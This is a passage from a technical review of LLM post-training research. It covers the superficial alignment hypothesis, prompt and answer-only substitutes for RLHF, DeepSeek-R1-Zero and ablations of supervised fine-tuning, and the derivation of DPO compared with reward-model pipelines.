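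*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) applied the same prompt to several recent model families and found that the developers' tuned models did better in most cases. The gap therefore depends on the tuned model used for comparison, and matching the 2023 versions of Llama and Mistral does not show that a prompt can match RLHF in general.

### Training without instructions

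A base model can learn to follow instructions from fine-tuning on answers alone. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the answers in the LIMA dataset, without the questions. In length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons, this model won 43.3% of the time against the same base model fine-tuned on the full question-answer pairs, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model without fine-tuning won 2.4% of the time against the same opponent.

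The explanation seems to be that the base model can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability it assigned to the right answer to a question with the probability it assigned to the answer to a different question. The right answer was more probable in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. But a base model can assign both answers a lower probability than some other continuation, such as another question. Training on answers alone makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing knowledge then makes the matching answer more likely than the others.

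Narrow training data also had broad effects. Llama 2 7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics, although the test covers many other kinds of request. Training on chess games did not help, with a win rate of 2.1%. Combining the base model's predictions with three hand-written rules gave a win rate of 24.4% with no further training. The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, penalise repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts.

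The opponent in all these tests was a model tuned on about a thousand examples, so the results show how little a base model needs to start answering, but not how close it comes to RLHF models. A model that wins 24% of comparisons is still much worse than its opponent. Instructions in the pretraining data could explain some of the effect, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the tests on OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately added any. Training on answers alone again won about 43.7% of comparisons. Deliberately added instructions are therefore an unlikely explanation, though ordinary web text can also contain assistant-like dialogue.

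### What judged comparisons reward

Much of this evidence depends on a person or a language model judging which answer is better, and these judgments can strongly favor the less accurate model. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 solved problems from GSM8K, then tested both on new GSM8K problems. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the more accurate model in 0.24%.

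Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward chatbot-style answers. GSM8K solutions are terser, so a model that imitates them looks less helpful even when it is right. But on questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

Longer answers can also earn higher ratings. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, had GPT-4 rate answers to controversial questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's Ark. Llama 2 7B Chat wrote 412 words on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 98. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's shorter answers as more factual (4.65 against 4.26), but less helpful (4.37 against 4.78) and much less deep (3.08 against 4.48). Some of the gap in helpfulness and depth is fair, since a longer answer can cover more. But a prompt or training set that makes a base model write at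 length can raise several ratings without making its answers more accurate.

Lin and colleagues rated six qualities separately to make the effects of length and style visible. Length cannot explain their result for Llama 2 70B, because the prompted model's answers were shorter, averaging 171 words compared with 258 after RLHF. Style may explain part of it, since the prompted model scored 4.85 for engagement, above two versions of GPT-4 (4.62 and 4.61), but below both for helpfulness and factuality. Averaging the six ratings gives engagement as much weight as factuality.

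In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with one another (82%). GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the workers, but both may favour the same polished style, so using human judges does not necessarily remove that bias.

### Tests with correct answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, code, instruction following and multi-step questions. The sets ranged from 100 examples to as many as 10,000. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

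$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ differs between models and tasks. Under this law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/b}$, which would be about 1.6 if $b$ were 5. The pattern has to break down before accuracy reaches 100%, but it is evidence against the idea that a few hundred examples bring out everything the model can do.

The team then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and changed little after that, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. The hypothesis therefore describes style much better than reasoning. It is less clear that the later examples taught new abilities, since they may have brought out existing ones.

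Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the URIAL prompt on Llama 2 7B, for which it had closed 91% of the gap in judged ratings. On GSM8K it closed only about 6% of the gap, raising accuracy from 3.7% to 4.9%, while Llama 2 Chat scored 23.0%. With the stronger 13-billion-parameter base model, the same prompt closed 43% of the GSM8K gap.

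On a set of harmful requests, the URIAL prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 1.29, close to Llama 2 Chat's 1.00. Training the model on the LIMA examples instead raised the score to 4.63, so it helped with harmful requests more than the untuned model did. This is apparently because LIMA trains the model to be helpful with very few examples of refusal. Only 13 of its thousand examples are refusals, compared with one of URIAL's three.

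### Where post-training changes the network

Chen and colleagues also proposed a testable definition of "superficial". A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. The team froze the rest of the base model and trained only a correction to this last layer:

$$\hat{l}_b=(W_b+\Delta W_b)\,f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b(x)$ is the list of numbers that the frozen base model computes from the text $x$, $W_b$ is the original last layer, $\Delta W_b$ is the correction, and $\hat{l}_b$ contains the scores for the next token. Training adjusts the correction to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the tuned model. Any improvement from this correction counts as superficial, because the layers that relate words to one another have not changed.

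For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the correction recovered all of the tuned models' gains in safety and, on average, 78% of their gains in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. In one example, the corrected model laid out a shopping problem in the same orderly steps as the tuned model, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) suggests that changes in how a model answers can also begin much earlier in the network. The study compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from the network's internal states, and checked whether the model's own answers reflected the same information.

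One task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse. Laubrock found that it lowered their sensitivity, $d'$, by 0.34 on average. A $d'$ of zero means that a judge cannot tell the two classes apart, and a negative value means that it tends to rank them the wrong way round. Post-training improved the answers on another task, which was to judge whether negated statements were true. The probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

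This fits the hypothesis insofar as the base models already represented the information and post-training changed how they used it. But the change extended beyond the output. In the two models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock traced the change on the authorship task to SFT and to the early layers of the network. Even if a correction to the last layer reproduces some effects of post-training, post-training itself may work differently.

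Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. A small amount of training can therefore reverse a model's judgment, not just change the format of its answers.

### The shortest program that adapts a model

Part of the disagreement arises because the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with a measure of how much information it takes to adapt a model.

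They start with a task $T$, which consists of possible inputs, their probabilities and a rule for scoring outputs. In GSM8K, the inputs are the problems and a correct answer scores 1. The complexity of the task at a performance level $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program whose average score is at least $\delta$. A program that solved such problems from scratch would presumably have to be very long. The team then lets the program use the weights $\theta$ of a trained model without counting their length:

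$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the team built many and used the shortest that reached each score. Its length is an upper limit on the minimum, since a shorter program may exist. Some programs put worked examples in the prompt, some fine-tune the model on a few examples before it answers, and others add a small set of trained weights. The length includes the Python script and any examples or weights, but not standard software libraries.

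The model itself compresses the examples. If it assigns a token probability $p$, encoding that token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Examples to which the model assigns high probability therefore add very little length.

Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Much of that length was ordinary code, since most of the scripts were 2,000 to 4,000 bits on their own. The checkpoints came from before midtraining, so the instruction data selected for that phase cannot explain the result.

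Before post-training, the models needed far longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. Post-training therefore shortened the program needed for top performance on GSM8K by a factor of roughly 500 for Olmo3-7B and several million for SmolLM3.

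Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. This could explain part of the drop, because a model already trained for a benchmark needs less help to score well on it. The team ran further experiments on translation and on a task about logical relations between sentences to separate this effect from a more general one. Post-training may also do more than make existing abilities easier to reach, since the best GSM8K score that any program got from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it.

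The new definition resolves part of the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. If accuracy keeps rising with more data, a higher accuracy target requires a longer program. But the definition sets no limit on how long a program can be and still count as superficial, so it turns a claim that could be false into a question of degree. The new definition also gives a reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' definition, because retraining the last layer produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives.

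A short program can still take a lot of work to find. Specifying one of two candidate prompts takes one bit, but learning which one people prefer may take thousands of ratings. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the search that produced it or the human work behind its examples.

### Where the substitutes got their alignment signal

A prompt or training set that replaces RLHF may contain the results of someone else's RLHF. Lin and colleagues took URIAL's opening instructions from Llama 2 Chat's system prompt, and wrote its example answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 because users prefer that style. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with no examples, 3.18 with ordinary examples in a plain style, and 4.33 with URIAL. Its safety rating was 1.97 with the plain examples and 4.29 with URIAL. URIAL adds instructions and an example refusal as well as a style,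 so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most, but all three follow the practice of aligned assistants.

Lake and colleagues tested whether a base model can produce a tuned model's answers at all by putting more and more of the tuned model's output into the prompt. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either. They sampled five answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 434 controversial questions and kept the one most similar to Llama 2 Chat's answer.

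| Prompt for the base model | Similarity to Llama 2 Chat, best of five |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.24 |
| URIAL with example answers written by Llama 2 Chat | 0.26 |
| The same, plus a summary of each answer, including the one to be matched | 0.31 |

Lake and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover the behaviour of tuned models from base models. Two answers from Llama 2 Chat to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36. On a set of 50 open-ended questions, the base model's answers with the best prompt had a similarity of 0.33 to the tuned model's answers, compared with 0.34 between the tuned model's own answers.

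That holds for what the base model can write, but the summary reveals what the answer should contain, including whether it takes a side. The comparison also favours the base model by setting its best answer out of five against an average pair of answers from the tuned model. Averaged over all five, the similarity with the summary prompt was 0.25. GPT-4 still rated those answers lower for helpfulness, at 4.38 against 4.78. The tests covered only 7-billion-parameter models.

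Other substitutes also depended on people's preferences or on tuned models.

| Study | What replaced post-training | Source of its content | How the team measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 examples | Popular web answers and the researchers' own | Crowd workers and GPT-4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Fixed prompt | Llama 2 Chat's system prompt; style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
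| Hewitt and colleagues | Answers without questions | The LIMA examples | AlpacaEval's judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Correction to the last layer | Llama 2 Chat's predictions | Benchmarks |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Short programs for IFEval | Correct answers from a model trained with RLVR | Automatic checks |

The LIMA examples depend least on earlier tuned models, but even they contain a preference signal. Zhou and colleagues chose Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and those scores come from users' votes. The InstructGPT team's prompt for plain GPT-3 also reflects preferences, because the team used the reward model to select it.

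Lin and colleagues report three of the scores needed for the four-score test on Llama 2 7B: 2.90 with neither RLHF nor URIAL, 4.33 with URIAL alone and 4.47 with RLHF alone. They don't report the score with both, but it cannot exceed 5, the top of the scale. The interaction contrast is therefore at most $5-4.33-4.47+2.90=-0.90$. The ceiling guarantees part of this negative value, but the low score with neither shows that the base model needed one of them to score well. On this measure, RLHF is largely redundant when the URIAL prompt is present, but it is not dispensable.

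Showing that no alignment signal was needed would require a substitute for RLHF made without any knowledge of what people want from an assistant, and a base model whose pretraining text contained no assistants. Hewitt and colleagues' three rules come closest to meeting the first condition because they contain no example answers. But the researchers wrote the rules knowing what a good answer looks like, and the resulting model still lost about three-quarters of its comparisons with a model tuned on a thousand examples.

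## What is lost when supervised fine-tuning is skipped?

The URIAL prompt and the LIMA training set still gave the model examples of how an assistant answers. Since 2025, several teams have removed these examples and run reinforcement learning directly on a base model.

Anthropic's earlier work is sometimes mistaken for such a removal. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt $C$ of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all. They then trained a copy of the model to predict without the prompt what the original predicted with it, by minimising

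$$L(\theta)=D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the copy, and $X$ is the text that follows the prompt. The copy behaves roughly as if the prompt were always there. Anthropic's RLHF assistants of 2022 started from models trained this way, without separate SFT demonstrations. But the 14 conversations are demonstrations too, so the method still uses human writing, though less than SFT does.

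### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of actually removing SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO for 10,400 steps on mathematics, coding and logic problems. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model could discover, since such solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking behind them.

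At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. GRPO then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes an answer more likely when its $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Half of the reward was for a correct result and half for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. A short template introduced every question as part of a conversation with an assistant that thinks before it answers. The model saw no example answers, but the template and the format reward specified a layout that SFT would normally teach.

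R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model and had ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English within one answer. After the reasoning, the model gave only the result, without explaining it to the reader. The reward did not penalise any of this. R1-Zero also scored 46.6 on IFEval, below its own base model (58.6) and far below DeepSeek-V3 (86.1). On AlpacaEval it won 24.7% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%.

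### Why DeepSeek restored a fine-tuning stage

Guo and colleagues say they restored SFT in the final model, DeepSeek-R1, for mainly "product-driven" reasons. To make the "cold-start" data, they had R1-Zero, which had skipped SFT, solve thousands of problems, and they kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more using those rewrites as examples, and people checked the results. Most of the data's content therefore came from a model trained without SFT. The new style uses "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, which the team acknowledges may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

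Even after fine-tuning on the same cold-start data, a 7-billion-parameter model began mixing languages during reinforcement learning. An extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language stopped the mixing, left mathematics scores about the same, and slightly lowered coding scores. The mixing therefore came at least partly from a reward that did not depend on which language the model used.

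For the final model, DeepSeek returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples before another round of reinforcement learning. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, sampled from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The team considers SFT indispensable for tasks like creative writing, which have no reliable reward.

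### Two ablations of SFT

DeepSeek changed several things between R1-Zero and R1, but two smaller studies compare training with and without SFT more directly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, trained a model to judge whether solutions to competition mathematics problems are correct. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-Zero*, trained a model to solve such problems, while a larger model wrote new ones in response to the smaller model's mistakes.

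| | *Libra* | *Socratic-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| SFT data | Judgments and solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | 1,500 hard mathematics problems |
| Training after SFT | GRPO | Three rounds of DPO |
| Test | Judging solutions | AIME 2024 |
| SFT only | About 77% | 9.3% |
| Later training only | 68.9% | 11.98% |
| Both | 81.7% | 28.02% |

Skipping supervised fine-tuning lowered the final score in both *Libra* and *Socratic-Zero*. In *Libra*, reinforcement learning from the base model still raised accuracy steadily, though more slowly than from the fine-tuned model, and accuracy ended about level with GPT-4.1 (69.1%). In *Socratic-Zero*, the base model started at 9.64% and gained only 2.34 points over three rounds.

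The interaction contrasts probably have opposite signs. For *Libra* the contrast is $81.7-68.9-77+s(\varnothing)$, which is negative unless the untrained base model scored above about 64%. Such a high score is unlikely, since guessing scores 50% on this test and GPT-4o scored 65.8%, so SFT and reinforcement learning are probably partly redundant here. For *Socratic-Zero* the contrast is positive, between about 12 and 16 points, depending on which of the two base-model scores reported by Wang and colleagues is used (5.1% or 9.64%). SFT added little by itself but greatly increased the gain from later training.

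One reason for the difference is what the SFT data contained. In *Libra*, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone because it trained the model to copy the judgments of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 78.8% on the same test. Guo and colleagues found something similar with the same base model, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with no reinforcement learning. When the SFT data comes from a stronger model, skipping SFT also removes what the base model would have learned from it, so much more is lost than a format or a style.

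The task also matters, because a model that guesses "correct" or "incorrect" is right half the time and so earns rewards from the start. But a lack of early rewards does not explain the failure in *Socratic-Zero*. Wang and colleagues chose starting problems that the base model solved between 10% and 70% of the time, and they used a reference solution as the preferred answer whenever all eight attempts failed. The prompt is also an unlikely cause, since both teams asked the base model to reason before answering.

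The later training is a more plausible cause. The GRPO runs in *Libra* generated new answers throughout and took about 400 to 500 steps to level off. The DPO runs in *Socratic-Zero* were capped at 10 to 200 steps and 2,048 tokens per example, which leaves little room for the long, self-correcting reasoning that R1-Zero developed. The base models also differ in size by a factor of four, and neither team varied these factors one at a time.

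In *Socratic-Zero*, nearly all of the gap between the models with and without SFT appeared in the third and last round. After two rounds they scored 14.48% and 11.15%, respectively. In the third, the model with SFT nearly doubled its score, while the other model's score barely changed. The jump is too large to be testing noise, but it comes from a single training run of each kind, and an experiment stopped after two rounds would have shown only a small effect.

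SFT can also do harm. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, and then ran the same reinforcement learning from several checkpoints. With 10 steps of SFT, the final average score was close to that of reinforcement learning without SFT. With more than 20 steps, or roughly 10,000 examples, it was substantially lower. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion about ordinary written solutions. The effect of skipping SFT depends on the dataset, and training on one without worked-out reasoning may be worse than skipping SFT altogether.

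### Which base models can start without SFT

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the answers in a group receive the same reward, because every $A_i$ is then zero. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6% on AIME 2024. At that rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would be useful. The figure falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to under 2% at 0.1%. These are only rough guides because real questions vary in difficulty, but they show why a few usable first attempts matter so much, and why SFT can be essential for a model that produces almost none. The tool-calling models in *Agentic-DPO* are an extreme case, because the grader could not read their outputs at all before SFT.

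Ettinger and colleagues reduce this waste by drawing new questions until each batch is full of groups with mixed results. They found that this made training much more stable in their Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs, which apply reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data, but the midtraining data still contained instructions.

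Base models differ greatly in how they respond to reinforcement learning without SFT. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that Qwen models improve readily, while Llama models tend to give a final answer too early and repeat themselves. The paper then tests midtraining, in which Llama is trained further on text rich in mathematics and reasoning before any reinforcement learning. More midtraining, up to 100 billion tokens in one experiment, led to better results after reinforcement learning, and a longer run made Llama a suitable starting point without a separate SFT stage.

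*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) identifies reasoning habits that Llama may have lacked. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B in the same way on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. The researchers also looked for two other habits, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target.

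They then fine-tuned Llama briefly on examples that showed these habits, after which it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones if the reasoning showed the same habits, so the fine-tuning did not need to teach Llama how to win the game. Continued pretraining on mathematical web text selected for these habits had a similar effect, so either method can substitute for the other. These results come from small models and one game, but they agree with the results from *OctoThinker* on mathematics.

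Model size also affects whether reinforcement learning works without SFT. Guo and colleagues first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning from the base model, compared with 7.9% for its developer's instruction-tuned version. It was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included that model's reasoning. A small model can therefore start reinforcement learning without SFT if its pretraining has prepared it for the task.

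### Losses that accuracy does not show

SFT can give a model a readable format, usable first attempts and a style that people like. A template and a format reward can also produce the readable format. A well-prepared base model can already produce usable attempts without SFT, and reinforcement learning can then lengthen and improve its reasoning, as it did in R1-Zero. Style is harder to replace because a check on the final answer does not measure it.

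The table below compares these effects using DeepSeek's intermediate models. The "SFT only" model was fine-tuned only on the cold-start data, and the model in the next column was also trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning.

| Measure | Base | RL only (R1-Zero) | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | not reported | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
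| LiveCodeBench (coding) | not reported | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | not reported | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

On AIME, SFT raises the base model's score by 43.4 points but lowers it by 3.9 when reinforcement learning follows. The difference between these effects, the interaction contrast, is −47.3 points, so on this test SFT is redundant once the model has had enough reinforcement learning. However, the cold-start data came from R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so that training indirectly produced much of the 43.4-point gain.

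SFT raises the IFEval score by 13.1 points on the base model and by 25.4 points when reinforcement learning follows, a contrast of +12.3. The gain is larger in the second case because reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at following instructions. The run after SFT also used the language reward, so this is not a clean ablation. But the reward probably doesn't explain the 25-point gap, which was already there before that run began. A team that looked only at AIME would conclude that it could safely skip SFT, and would release a model that had become worse at following instructions.

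Some of this loss may be recoverable without demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning that included IFEval-style requirements, and its IFEval score rose from 75.9 to 88.2. That model had already been through SFT and DPO, so the result does not show that a base model would do as well. When they trained only on checkable instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. They kept both high by mixing in other tasks, including some where a language model judged the answers. Without SFT, a team would need a reward for each behaviour it wants to keep, including those that only a person or another model can assess.

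## What is lost when the reward model or the preference labels are dropped?

Many pipelines now skip the separate reward model, as DPO does, or take their labels or rewards from an existing model instead of collecting new human comparisons. Either change could remove the information in human preferences or supply it in another way.

### How DPO absorbs the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty for moving away from a reference model (normally the SFT model). For a single prompt $x$, the objective is to make this as large as possible:

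$$E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The best possible model can be written down exactly:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi_r$, the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.1 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

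Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The loss that trains a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

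$$L_{DPO}(\theta)=-E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The two models are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

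This is the reward model's loss, with a log-ratio of two language models in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can. DPO removes the separate reward network, the generation of answers during training, and the reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps the preference labels, the reference model and $\beta$, so its success is no evidence that preference information is dispensable.

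### Where DPO and RLHF differ in practice

The DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset. It falls whenever the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, even if both become less likely. In that case, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states formally that every RLHF solution is also a DPO solution, but that DPO has other solutions too. In RLHF, the reward model also scores new answers from the model being trained, including ones unlike any in the dataset.

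It is puzzling that those scores help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that generating more answers cannot create any. Of the explanations it considers, the paper finds most support for one that applies when good answers are easier to recognise than to write. In that case, a reward model is relatively easy to learn from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning has to search only among the language models whose answers this reward model scores highly.

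In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared training with and without a separate reward model on the same data. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired assistant answers, but relabelled it with a "golden" reward model so that the true preferences were known. They trained one set of Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs. For the other set, they first fitted a reward model to those pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. Over three rounds, that reward model then picked the best and worst of the language model's new answers for further DPO.

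The second method won more often at both sizes. The separate reward model also estimated the true preferences better than the reward implied by the DPO-trained model, and it judged newly generated answers more accurately. Zhang and colleagues then returned to fixed pairs but replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities estimated by a separate reward model. This performed about as well as the iterative method and took about 42% less training time. Offline DPO therefore seems to be hurt by its poorer preference estimates, in addition to never seeing newly generated answers. The last result is weaker evidence than the first because this version fits the reward model with a helper language model, which may add knowledge.

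### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied four factors in preference training to measure how much each one matters. The starting point was Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2 that averaged 56.8 on the paper's benchmarks.

| Factor | Change tested | Average score | Effect on one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst to best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 | Safety: 58.1 to 91.9 |
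| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, mean of five datasets | +0.7 | Coding: +2.9 |
| Reward model | 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 | GSM8K: 53.0 to 58.0 |
| Prompts | More mathematics and code, with the 70B reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 | GSM8K: 58.0 to 56.5 |

The table lists the factors in the order Ivison and colleagues rank them. Preference training mostly changed truthfulness and instruction following. None of the 14 datasets changed the model's factual knowledge score by more than a point.

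The ranking depends partly on the options compared. The 14 datasets differ in size, source and quality, and the worst of them, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, made the model much less safe. The three best are only 1.8 points apart. PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points in safety depends on an earlier Chatbot Arena dataset. Models trained on that dataset scored 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. Without it, PPO was slightly behind DPO on safety.

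The choice of prompts and the size of the reward model also interact. Changing the prompts made no difference to the general average, but training with the 70B reward model on prompts from GSM8K's own training set raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%. Smaller reward models gained less from such prompts. A reward model that does better on its own benchmark does not necessarily produce a better assistant. Adding more data to the 13B reward model raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the assistant trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

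*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, supports part of this ranking by repeating that data matters more than the algorithm, but it relies on the 2024 experiments. It also says those experiments showed that DPO can match PPO when the data is good, but PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, and its lead was no larger on the other four.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with DPO, PPO and GRPO. GRPO did best. All three methods used the same reward model, which also scored fresh answers for the DPO runs, so the comparison doesn't test training without one. They found that a strong reward model was instrumental to their results and that real users' prompts were better for chat than synthetic ones. Ivison and colleagues had ranked these two factors, the reward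 model and the prompts, last. Neither this study nor that of Zhang and colleagues varied all four factors. Together they support the view that training on fresh, scored answers works better than offline DPO, but they give no reason to treat the rest of Ivison and colleagues' ranking as fixed.

### Noisy and reversed labels

Labels can contain many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose people prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is then flipped at random. The first answer now wins with probability

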